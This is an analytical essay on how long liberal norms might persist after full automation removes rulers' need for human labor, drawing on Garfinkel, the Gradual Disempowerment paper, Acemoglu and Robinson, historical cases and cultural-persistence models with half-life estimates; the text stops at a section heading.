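# How long liberal norms might outlast the labor incentives that created them

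## The argument that liberal norms depend on the value of human labor

Liberal norms are shared expectations that people choose their rulers, have equal legal standing and hold rights that the powerful must respect. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time nearly all were dictatorships. Liberal norms spread widely only in the past two centuries or so, during and after the Industrial Revolution. According to one family of economic theories, they spread then because rulers and owners had come to need the work, taxes and military service of ordinary people, which gave them a reason to treat those people well (the labor incentive). Full automation, in which machines do nearly all valuable work and human labor has little economic value, would remove that incentive.

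It is less clear whether the norms would disappear along with the incentives, because a norm can outlive its cause. Parents teach it to children who never knew the circumstances behind it, judges go on applying old statutes, and politicians may keep following a rule because they expect trouble if they break it. Social scientists call this persistence. How much it would protect people after full automation depends on whether the norms fade in, say, ten years or four hundred.

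### From usefulness to rights

The argument starts from what industrial rulers and employers needed. A landowner in a farming society could live well off people who could not read, as long as they handed over part of the harvest. A factory owner wanted workers who could learn a trade and keep to a schedule. A government competing with other industrial powers wanted a large army of motivated soldiers and a productive population to tax. These needs gave ordinary people leverage, the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold something. They could strike, resist the draft or evade taxes, and growing cities made it easier to gather a crowd that could frighten a government. Rulers secured cooperation by offering public schooling and, in time, votes and legal rights. Full automation would remove this leverage, because nobody can win a concession by withholding work that a machine does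 better and more cheaply.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three hundred years "because they've needed us". He attributes this more to competition between countries than to moral enlightenment, which he thinks had little to do with it. In his account, countries that educated their people and let them share power ended up with stronger armies and higher output, and other countries had to do the same or fall behind.

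The argument explains why powerful people granted rights but not why they still honor them, so a reader can accept every step and still reject the conclusion. Powerful people may now honor rights out of habit, conviction, respect for the law or fear of one another. If those reasons are sufficient without the labor incentive, rights could survive long after it ends, but if they have always depended on it, rights would survive only briefly.

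### Democracy as a valley

In *Is democracy a fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2021) starts with the historical record before turning to theory. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of hundred years before it died out. Other trends of similar length have also reversed. Witch-hunting, for example, took off in Europe early in the sixteenth century and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth. On this reasoning, two centuries of spreading democracy are weak evidence about the next ten centuries.

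Theory makes Garfinkel more worried. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who model democracy as a concession that elites make when refusing would be worse for them. Industrialization gave elites less to lose by conceding, because voters cannot divide a car factory as easily as an estate, and because tax-funded schools also supply the owners with skilled workers. Automation would give them more to lose again. Garfinkel expects a world without work to have two main kinds of income, welfare payments and investment returns, and perhaps a huge class living on welfare. Demands for radical redistribution might grow, because wealth would plainly have nothing to do with merit and seizing it would disrupt production less. But people would have less power to enforce those demands, since strikes and draft resistance would be useless and automated systems might suppress protests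 more effectively than human police. He therefore describes the present as a little valley between industrialization and widespread automation, where conditions suit democracy, with ground on either side where it can hardly grow.

He also sees two ways in which automation could help. In a much richer world, elites might be more willing to share, since giving up half of an enormous fortune would matter little to them. Automating vote counting and law enforcement could also entrench democratic institutions, though the same automation could entrench a dictatorship.

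Garfinkel estimated the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy in a thousand years than do today, assuming that at least a million people exist then and still largely govern themselves. He first put it at 80%, then lowered it to 65% after some reflection and called the figure mostly made up. The estimate is of limited use here because it rests mainly on how rare democracy has been in history, and only secondarily on automation. It also covers any speed of decline, from a collapse ten years after full automation to a slow fade over eight centuries.

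In the discussion below the essay, one reader quoted the four-in-five figure and objected that saying long trends "often" reverse is vague, since "often" could mean 5% of a very large set. The same reader proposed a database of historical trends to work out how long different kinds usually last, and wondered whether persistence studies already had relevant findings. Garfinkel liked the idea. Another reader cited research on democratic breakdown to argue that an established democracy reinforces itself, because norms, identities and the distribution of power all shift to fit it. Garfinkel doubted that this could sustain democracy for centuries after the conditions that produced it had gone. Both positions depend on how quickly democracy would erode without those conditions, and neither Garfinkel nor the reader had an estimate.

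In a third exchange, a reader suggested that the period between full automation and a future too strange for the word "democracy" to apply might be short, and that attachment to the status quo might preserve democracy until then. Garfinkel agreed that the length of this period probably matters a lot. The rate at which norms weaken therefore matters even if it is fairly fast, because a norm that loses half its strength every fifty years would still give decent protection over a decade, though poor protection over a millennium.

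### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from democracy to the economy and culture. It argues that incremental progress in AI, even without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in ability, could cause people to permanently lose influence over the systems they depend on. People now keep those systems roughly in line with their wishes partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because no economy, army or ministry can run without human work and thought. The paper notes that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

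For the state, they trace the loss through taxes, force and law. They argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure that its citizens have a voice, and they point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from outside the domestic economy, for instance from oil exports, and little from taxing their people. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the person who gave it; automated forces would weaken both checks. Officials and judges use their own discretion to bend the letter of the law, and AI systems could take over much of that work as well.

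Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument to Garfinkel's, but their claim is stronger. They hold that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". Taken literally, "only" means that habit and conviction would not keep these systems aligned once human participation was no longer necessary. They support the claim with history and a comparison to rentier states, and add that societies can change radically within a few years, with governments seizing property and revoking rights. These are examples of norms failing, but justifying "only" would also require knowing how often norms held after the incentives behind them disappeared.

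In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, describes a further pressure that even sincere belief in liberal norms might not withstand. People without jobs would have a lot of time for activism. He argues that governments can tolerate blocked roads and mass protests while most people have work to go to, but that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, a state that allowed such agitation might collapse or lose out to rivals that restricted civil liberties. Garfinkel's elites can choose whether to honor old rights, and norms can influence that choice, whereas in Duvenaud's account even a ruler who believes in free assembly faces pressure to curb it. How much the persistence of norms matters depends partly on which account is closer to the truth.

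Labor's share of income roughly measures how far the labor incentive has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues say that share has been around 60% of US output for more than a century. AI has not yet replaced labor on a large scale. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported low unemployment, though the rate fell that month because people left the workforce. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 19% behind that of their peers in less exposed work, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. They leave open whether AI caused the gap. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent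 graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

The labor incentive may grow before it disappears. While machines can do only some tasks, demand for people to do the rest often rises, and *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, the incentive would stay strong until late in the process and then drop suddenly, rather than declining over generations and allowing time for other supports for liberal norms to develop.

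### Four things that can persist

The phrase "liberal norms" covers several things that may not last equally long. One is private attitudes toward elections, equal standing and rights. Surveys measure these attitudes directly. A person who is thirty when the labor incentive ends may hold the same views at eighty, so attitudes alone could sustain liberal norms for some decades.

Even if every adult in a country believed in equal rights, the belief could disappear when they died if their children learned something else from schools, friends or screens. Whether it outlasts the people who remember the old incentive therefore depends on whether parents pass it on to their children.

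Formal institutions such as constitutions, courts and electoral rolls can persist without people continually renewing their belief in them, and their founders usually made them hard to amend. They can last for centuries with little change, but can also end within hours.

Liberal norms also depend on the willingness of powerful people to obey them. A court can rule against a president, but the ruling matters only if the president complies or other powerful people insist on it. Whether this small group obeys depends on their guesses about what everyone else, including soldiers, police and officials, would do if they refused. Automating those jobs therefore affects obedience more directly than it affects anyone's private beliefs.

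Liberal institutions and public belief in liberal norms can both outlast rulers' obedience to those norms. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue and humans hold formal sovereignty, but votes have little effect on what the government does. A population could also go on believing in its rights for generations under rulers who ignore them. Surveys of attitudes are plentiful, but there are few records of what rulers did after they lost a reason to obey. The argument about AI is mostly about rulers, so finding that attitudes fade slowly would be good news, but it would not show that anyone in power would act on them.

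### Half-lives

A common unit helps in comparing such different kinds of persistence. The half-life of a norm is the time in which half of its prevalence, or half of a gap in attitudes between two groups, disappears. Suppose that a share *r* of a gap survives each generation. After *n* generations the surviving share is *r* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *r*ⁿ. The half-life is the value of *n* at which *r*ⁿ equals one half, and taking logarithms gives

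*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *r*.

If 70% of a gap survives each generation, 49% is left after two, so the half-life must be slightly under two generations. The formula gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.7, or about 1.9. With 25 years to a generation, that is nearly 50 years. Other rates give very different answers:

| Share of the gap that survives one generation | Half-life in generations | Half-life in years | Share left after a century |
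|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 25 | 6% |
| 70% | 1.9 | 49 | 24% |
| 90% | 6.6 | 164 | 66% |
| 95% | 13.5 | 338 | 81% |

Raising the share that parents pass on from 90% to 95% doubles the half-life, so at these high rates a modest error in measuring transmission causes a large error in any forecast. The half-life can also be calculated from how much of an original gap remains. If a fifth remains after 200 years, and the gap has shrunk at a steady rate, its half-life is 200 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.2, or about 86 years.

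The assumption of a steady rate is often doubtful, because a gap may shrink quickly at first and then level off. A gap between groups can also halve without any liberal norm decaying. Suppose 80% of people in one region support equal legal standing and 40% do in another. The 40-point gap halves if support in the first region falls to 60%, which is decay, but it also halves if support in the second rises to 60%, which is the norm spreading. A half-life calculated from a study of a closing gap is therefore not evidence of decay unless we know which group changed.

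A half-life is harder to apply to a single institution, because half of a constitution rarely disappears while the rest survives. It can instead describe how many of a large group of institutions survive over time. If each had a 1% chance of breaking down in any given year, half would be gone after about 69 years, though any single one might fail in the first year or last three centuries.

### Tracing a norm to a vanished cause

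Researchers can't test full automation in a few countries and wait a hundred years, so much of the evidence comes from older incentives that have since disappeared. Persistence studies use statistics to link a condition in the distant past to attitudes or behavior measured much later. In an invented example, some districts of a country had mines two centuries ago, and the owners granted unusual freedoms to the skilled miners they needed. The mines closed in 1900. A researcher matches old employment records to a 2020 survey and finds that people in the former mining districts care more about equal rights than people elsewhere. Something appears to have persisted after the need for miners ended.

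But the districts may have differed before anyone dug a shaft. Mining companies may have preferred places where the local lords were already mild, and that mildness could explain the later attitudes even if the mines had no effect. A natural experiment gets around this problem. It is a historical event or accident of geography that exposed some groups and not others to a cause, much as an experimenter would. In the invented case, the accident is the location of the ore. Geology put ore under some districts and not their neighbors, regardless of their politics, so comparing districts with and without ore is fairer than comparing districts with and without mines.

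Such an accident can serve as an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Here the factor is ore and the suspected cause is mining. Suppose mines employed 30% of workers in districts with ore and 10% in districts without, and support for equal rights today is 64% in the first group and 60% in the second. Dividing the 4-point difference in support by the 20-point difference in employment gives an estimate of 0.2, meaning that each extra ten points of past mining employment raised present support by two points.

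The calculation is valid only if ore had no effect except through mining. If ore also brought railways, and railways brought newspapers and strangers, then the estimate attributes the railways' effect to the mines. The data alone cannot rule out every other route. Readers have to judge from what they know of the place and its history whether another route is likely, and competent readers may well disagree.

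## Whether the need for labor created liberal norms

The need for labor is one of several possible explanations for liberal norms. Full automation threatens a norm less if the norm arose from conviction or fear of revolt than if it arose from the need for labor. The economic theory of democracy that Garfinkel draws on is closer to the fear-of-revolt explanation. In that theory, poor people win the vote by threatening to revolt, whether or not anyone needs their work.

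### The vote as a credible promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why a rich elite would let poor people vote when poor voters can tax the rich. They model the decision as a game between an elite that starts with all the political power and a poor majority. In each period, both sides first learn whether a revolt is worth attempting. It usually isn't, because it would destroy everything worth taking, but a war or a depression can temporarily make it worthwhile. The elite then does nothing, taxes itself to pay the poor while keeping power, or permanently extends the vote. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they do, they always win and the elite loses everything.

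The elite would rather pay the poor than share power. But the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger passes, because nobody can enforce a promise to continue them. Extending the vote solves this problem, since a poor majority can then set taxes even after the danger has passed.

Suppose that a poor person earns 10 a year, that the largest feasible transfer adds 5, and that a revolt would bring 12 a year forever. People value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. No concession is then worth 100 to the poor person, revolt 120 and democracy 150. If the elite keeps power and pays only in dangerous years, which occur with probability *q*, the poor person gets 15 this year and an average of 10 + 5*q* in each later year. That is worth

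15 + 9 × (10 + 5*q*) = 105 + 45*q*.

The offer is worth at least as much as revolt only when *q* is at least one third. If danger comes one year in ten, the offer is worth 109.5 and the elite has to extend the vote, but if it comes every second year, the offer is worth 127.5 and the elite can keep power.

A more frequent threat of revolution makes democracy less likely, because it makes promises of money more believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the strongest labor movement in nineteenth-century Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

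The elite in this game never needs anyone's labor. Poor people have leverage because they can seize property, so automation would weaken that leverage only if it made revolts easier to defeat. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, accept that elites would lose this reason to redistribute if the risk of revolution fell to zero. They are unsure that the risk will fall, because new technology could also give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons.

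The model also assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people are harder to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties. The whole theory depends on this assumption, because a vote that disappeared along with the danger would be worth no more to the poor than a temporary payment. The model explains why people would demand a lasting institution, but it assumes that the institution will last, which is the point that matters most for the argument about AI.

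### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". His statement fits the theory, though he had good reason to say this to a parliament of landowners whatever his motives.

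In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) looked for better evidence in the Swing riots, in which English farm laborers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The second election was effectively a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. After they controlled for past results and local conditions, each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of seats. Riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect. The riot counts also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, as they would have if rioting had been more common in places that already leaned Whig.

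The Whigs' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, but 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two fifths. They also used travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, as an instrumental variable. The riots began near Sevenoaks and spread along the roads, so travel time helps to predict how many riots a place had, and Aidt and Franck argue that it had no other effect on the vote. This method gave estimates two to five times as large.

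Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalyzed the study and rejected its conclusion. Saiegh argues that the two sets of estimates differ because the riots' effects varied from place to place and did not increase linearly with the number of riots. On this reading, the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution moved voters. Aidt and Franck's own work on the Commons vote of March 1831, which reform won by 302 to 301, also gives a more mixed picture. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* finds that peaceful agitation and mass support were important and that political expedience played some role. But *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats also prompted reform in other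 European countries and in Africa. Fear of revolt probably contributed in 1832, but how much is uncertain.

The case fits poorly with the idea that people win rights by being useful. The rioters were landless laborers, and threshing machines were taking over some of their work. Any influence they had came from the damage they could do. They did not get the vote either. The Act extended it only to people who had substantial property or paid high rents, and the electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck found only limited support for modernization theory, which holds that economic development brings democracy.

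### Why Prussian lords freed their serfs

*Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2024) argues that the need for labor played a more direct part in ending serfdom in Prussia. Serfs owed their lords labor services. An overseer can force serfs to haul wood, but it is much harder to make them work carefully with expensive equipment. In the paper's model, a lord with little capital does best by keeping serfs at subsistence and taking the rest of what they produce. A lord with a lot of capital gains more from free workers, because wages give them a reason to learn a trade and take care, which makes his equipment more profitable. Above some level of capital per worker, lords free their serfs out of self-interest, even without compensation.

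Prussia abolished personal subjection in an 1807 edict, after its defeat by Napoleon, but most serfs still had to buy out their services. An 1821 ordinance set the price for the largest group of peasants at 25 times the annual value of those services, payable in money or land. Lords could speed up or delay a settlement, so the pace varied widely between counties. Ashraf and colleagues compared 261 counties by the number of water mills per 1,000 people in 1819. They chose mills because nobles owned nearly all of them and counties with more mills later had more factories.

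Lords in areas with more mills freed a larger share of their serfs between 1821 and 1848, and accepted lower payments for doing so. The lower payments help to rule out the explanation that serfs left faster because better jobs awaited them elsewhere, since they should then have been willing to pay more. The tobacco manufacturer Johann Gottlob Nathusius fits the pattern. He bought three estates in 1810 and 1811, built factories on them, insisted on cheap terms for his serfs and campaigned for better schools.

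Mills accounted for about as much of the variation in emancipation as workers' outside options did, and for much more than social uprisings or Enlightenment influence. The comparison with Enlightenment influence is rough, however, because Ashraf and colleagues measured it by Napoleonic occupation and by how many estates commoners had bought, neither of which shows what a lord believed. They also had no county figures for the original number of serfs, so they used rural population instead. Their claim has weakened since a 2017 draft. *Capital-Skill Complementarity and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* called the decline of forced labor an "inevitable by-product" of industrial production, but in the later version they write that industrial production "partly" drove it.

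The study is good evidence that a need for willing workers can end forced labor, but it does not show that the same need brings political rights. Prussian landowners had free workers for most of a century without giving them much say in government. Many peasants had to give up between a third and two thirds of their land to get free title to the rest, and until 1842 they needed a permit to settle in another municipality. Acemoglu and Robinson describe what followed as rule by a Prussian oligarchy, with unequal voting classes, spoken ballots and landlords who controlled the rural vote. Effective democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat and a serious threat of revolution.

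### Armies and votes

A government that needs millions of soldiers might offer them political rights in return. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied when governments had this need, using data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a very large army would soon have eaten all the food within reach and starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and it became possible to mobilize 10% or more of a population. They shrank again after about 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons spread. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution's idea of a nation in arms with creating the mass army.

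Their results suggest that technology determined how many soldiers governments wanted, but they don't show that soldiers got the vote in return. As evidence for that link, *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for democracy, cites research showing that European countries passed most universal suffrage laws around major wars. War also raised taxes, which gave citizens another claim to a say in how governments spent the money.

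The timing of suffrage laws only partly fits this explanation. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, eleven years before railways mattered much in war. Napoleon had already conscripted tens of thousands of men a year without giving them political power, though many dodged the draft, as *Drafting the Great Army* describes. Imperial Germany let all men over 25 vote for a parliament that could not appoint ministers, and still raised one of the largest armies in the world. Sweden stayed out of the First World War, yet its conservatives gave in to full democracy in 1918, when workers were protesting at home and revolution was spreading abroad. War can lead a government to extend the vote because it needs soldiers and taxes, or because the war has discredited it and left it open to revolt. A correlation between wars and suffrage laws cannot show which of these was the cause.

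### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris applies a similar idea to all of human history in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy largely determines how it can best organize itself, and that over time competition selects values that suit its economy. Groups with such values outgrow or conquer others, or the others copy them. Foragers move often and own little, and they tend to share and to resist anyone who tries to rule them. Farming societies depend on heavy labor and inherited land, and most came to accept kings, ranks and male authority. Societies that burn fossil fuels do well with educated workers and open markets, and their members come to favor political and gender equality.

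The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI, uses Morris's thesis to argue that incentives shape societies in the long run. It adds a military example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread out again. The essays also grant that the Enlightenment mattered and that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia.

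Morris printed replies from four critics in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford attacked the claim that each age gets the thought it needs, which he saw as itself an ideology. Any set of ruling values looks necessary if we assume that values exist because a society needs them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people happen to hold from the values they ought to hold. She doubted that people could keep holding a value if they thought of it only as a way to make their economy work. The historian Jonathan Spence complained that Morris's broad categories miss what life was like, and the novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would become of modern values if civilization collapsed.

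Seaford raises the most serious objection here, that showing equality suits industrial economies does not prove it spread for that reason. Even if Morris is right, his theory covers thousands of years and gives no rate of change, so it would fit whether values took ten years or ten generations to adjust to a new economy.

### Valuable labor without rights

People can also lose their freedom because their labor is valuable. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, the economist Evsey Domar (1970) considered a country with plenty of free land and few workers. A peasant there can leave and farm alone, so a landowner has to pay about what the peasant could earn that way, which leaves nothing for the landowner to live on. The government can protect landowners' income by forbidding peasants to leave. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist together,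 though any two can. His main example was Russia, which tied its peasants to the land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries while it was gaining territory.

Ashraf and colleagues cite later studies that support Domar. When Denmark brought back serfdom in the eighteenth century, farmhands' wages fell sharply because they could no longer move to better employers. Even in industrial Britain, employers' use of coercive labor law depended partly on how scarce workers were. Yet historians also credit scarce labor after the Black Death with freeing peasants. Domar knew that scarcity could lead to coercion or freedom, depending partly on politics. An employer who needs workers badly can pay them more or stop them from leaving. Force is more attractive when the work is easy to supervise and the government will return runaways.

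The Atlantic slave trade is the clearest example of labor that was valuable to its owners but brought the workers no rights. Britain abolished its part in the trade in 1807. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave colonies were still growing and profitable then, contrary to an older view that the plantations were in decline and abolition therefore cost little. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year for about sixty years, and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. They attribute the campaign mainly to religious Dissenters who saw slavery as a national sin and had enough votes in a closely divided Parliament to influence governments.

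Conviction therefore kept an expensive policy going for two generations, but abolitionists also needed political power, which economic change may have helped give them. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023) argues that industrial change shifted power within British society, and links the abolitionist movement to that shift. If so, industry helped abolition by strengthening people who already opposed slavery, not by creating a need for enslaved people to be free.

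Acemoglu and Robinson consider a broader version of the argument from ideas, in which the Enlightenment persuaded elites that excluding most people was unjust. They object that educated Europeans everywhere had access to Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratized long after Britain and France began to. This is evidence that ideas were not sufficient, but they may still have been necessary, since protesters have to decide what to demand and could demand something other than the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women. The British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that women got the vote mostly because society's view of them had changed, and because their votes were not expected to shift much money from rich to poor.

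### Which norms depended on the need for labor

Von Knebel's review sorts the reasons why rulers shared power into three groups: economic development with growing equality, war and security, and the rising value of educated workers. The last two are versions of the labor incentive, while the first concerns how much elites stand to lose. When incomes are more equal and the rich can move their capital abroad, they have less to fear from voters who want to tax them. Von Knebel also sees a problem with the argument from education, because schooling takes decades to produce benefits and these are spread across the whole economy, so no single factory owner gains much by supporting it. In Britain, Parliament committed itself to universal schooling in 1870, three years after it had given the vote to many urban workers.

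The review argues that fear of revolt was probably not the main force behind modern democracy, which contradicts Acemoglu and Robinson. Its main evidence is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, because rebels depend less on privately owned guns than on numbers, organization and soldiers who refuse to shoot. The review also concentrates on reforms that rulers started themselves, leaves out revolutions, and has no category for ideas or religion. It shows that recent writers on automation and democracy take the labor incentive seriously, but it was not designed to measure how scholars as a whole rank the causes.

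The premise that labor's value created liberal norms is strongest for freedom from forced labor. But full automation would remove owners' reason to enslave workers as well as a reason to keep them free and willing, since nobody gains from forcing people to do work that machines do better. People whose work has no value would be more at risk of neglect or exclusion than of enslavement.

The premise that the need for labor created liberal norms is about half right for poor men's right to vote. Governments' need for soldiers and taxes probably helped, but so did the fear of revolt, which does not depend on anyone having a job. How much of that fear would survive automation depends mainly on who or what does the policing. The premise is weakest for the abolition of the slave trade and for women's suffrage, where conviction seems to have mattered more. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that societies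 serve human interests "only" because they need human participation is therefore too strong as an account of how these norms arose.

However, these convictions took effect partly through Parliament. The Dissenters had seats there to bargain over, and working men had already forced their way in by the time British women won the vote. Norms that owe little to the labor incentive may still depend on institutions it strongly influenced, and could weaken if those institutions failed.

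## Models of how a norm outlives its payoff

History gives some idea of which liberal norms the labor incentive helped create, but little idea of how fast they would weaken without it. Formal models help because each links a reason for following an outdated norm to a pattern of decline. If people follow the norm because they copy their elders, it fades at a steady rate. If their parents taught them to value it, it may fade slowly and then level off. If they follow it because they expect trouble from others when they break it, it may hold for decades and then collapse within days.

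### Copying elders

Learning which behavior works best takes time and involves damaging mistakes, so many people copy their elders. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, modeled this trade-off in the 1980s. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) uses a simple version based on the work of the anthropologist Alan Rogers.

Each generation chooses between two actions. The one that suits current conditions earns a payoff of β, and the other loses β. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. Learners give up κ, which is smaller than β, to find out which action is right. Copiers give up nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation.

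Copying works well while it is rare, because most of the people available to copy are learners. As it spreads, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose information is older and more likely to be wrong. The population settles where both types do equally well. The share of copiers is then

*x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)),

and if Δ is larger than κ/β, nobody copies.

Suppose that learning uses up half the benefit of making the right choice, and that the chance of a shock is one in six. The formula then gives 80% copiers and 20% learners. If conditions change and a norm that everyone followed is no longer beneficial, the learners drop it at once. The copiers imitate the previous generation, in which everyone followed the norm, so 80% of people still follow it. In the next generation 80% copy again, but only 80% of the people they copy follow the norm, so the share falls to 64%, and then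 to 51% and 41% in the two generations after that. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 generations.

An outdated norm lasts longest where conditions have rarely changed:

| Chance of a shock per generation | Share who copy | Half-life of an outdated norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 12.8 generations (320 years) |
| 1 in 6 | 80% | 3.1 generations (78 years) |
| 1 in 3 | 50% | 1 generation (25 years) |
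| 1 in 2 or more | 0% | Gone within a generation |

These half-lives are probably too long even if the model's assumptions hold. Learners do better than copiers just after a change, so the share of learners should grow for a while and make the norm fade faster.

The model also assumes that a norm benefits everyone or no one. Full automation would end rulers' reason to respect rights, but ordinary people would still benefit from having them, so a citizen who thought it through would have no reason to give them up. The decline in the table therefore applies mainly to rulers and owners. They can afford good advice and may have a lot to gain from dropping a norm that restrains them, so the effort of learning may offset a smaller fraction of their benefit from the right choice. If that fraction is a quarter instead of half, the share of copiers in the example falls from 80% to 40% and the half-life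 from 78 years to 19.

People often follow a useful norm without knowing why it is useful. Giuliano and Nunn give the example of maize, which people in much of Latin America traditionally boil with limestone or ash. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, though the cooks did not know that. Someone who never connected equal rights with the value of labor may not think to reconsider those rights when labor loses its value. But people can abandon their values quickly when something else pays better. English Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century soon turned to privateering and large-scale slavery.

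### A test with fourteen centuries of climate

If the copying model is right, people whose ancestors lived through more change should care less about tradition. Giuliano and Nunn tested this with temperature, which affected how people needed to live but which people hardly affected before 1900. They used records such as tree rings, ice cores and corals to calculate the average temperature in each part of the world for each of 70 twenty-year generations, from 500 to 1900. They then measured how much this average varied between generations and matched the results to the historical homelands of nearly 1,300 ethnic groups.

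Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how much they resemble someone who finds tradition important, on a six-point scale. Across 74 countries, a typical difference in ancestral climate (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of 0.20 points in this rating, about a third of the typical difference between countries. Among people living in the same country, the difference was 0.08 points, or a twentieth of the typical difference between individuals.

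Giuliano and Nunn also found that old practices faded faster among peoples from unstable climates. A 10-point gap between countries in women's employment in 1970 corresponded to a 6.6-point gap in 2012 where ancestral climates had been most stable, and to no gap where they had been least stable. Polygamy and cousin marriage followed the same pattern. In American cities, about 32% of married women with an immigrant mother had a husband from the mother's country. A typical increase in ancestral instability lowered that chance by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered the chance that Americans of foreign ancestry spoke a foreign language at home by 3.1 points, from an average of 12%. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada were less likely to speak their traditional language if their ancestors' climate had varied more.

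A 2024 corrigendum by Giuliano and Nunn changed the wording of several passages but none of the estimates. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the original paper's text with the computer code for its analyses of individuals and found several major inconsistencies that the corrigendum had not fixed. They concluded that the relationship between ancestral climate and tradition is more nuanced than the original paper suggests.

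In an earlier version, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) list 26 coding mistakes, 14 of which they could correct. For example, the 1930 census did not ask which language Native Americans spoke at home, and the code counted children under five as not speaking one, though later censuses had not asked about them. The code also treated English as the ancestral language of French Canadians.

The corrections hardly changed the result for marriage, but the overall effect on speaking a foreign language at home fell to practically zero after Bertoli and colleagues dropped people with ancestors from countries where English is an official language and everyone outside an identified metropolitan area. They write that five of the seven language estimates lost statistical significance, though their table shows only four. The other three include the two most direct tests of whether parents pass their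 language on to their children, and in both the effect of climate grew. For Native Americans, the effect remained large after Bertoli and colleagues corrected for the census questions. It mostly vanished only when they also dropped people outside metropolitan areas, who made up more than half of the remaining sample.

In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, Giuliano and Nunn (2024) respond to the first version of the replication, arguing that their tables match their code and their conclusions hold. They accept that the Native American estimates weaken without rural residents, but argue that excluding them makes the sample unrepresentative. Their original code put all rural residents in one category, which undermines the claim to compare people living in the same place. When they gave each state its own rural category, the marriage and foreign-language results barely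 changed.

The study still gives some support to the copying model, mainly through its results on marriage and on how parents pass language to their children. The replication did not cover the comparisons between countries, but those are also the results that some other difference between countries could most easily explain. None of the tests measures how fast a norm fades after its payoff ends, so the half-lives in the table remain illustrations.

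### Parents who want children like themselves

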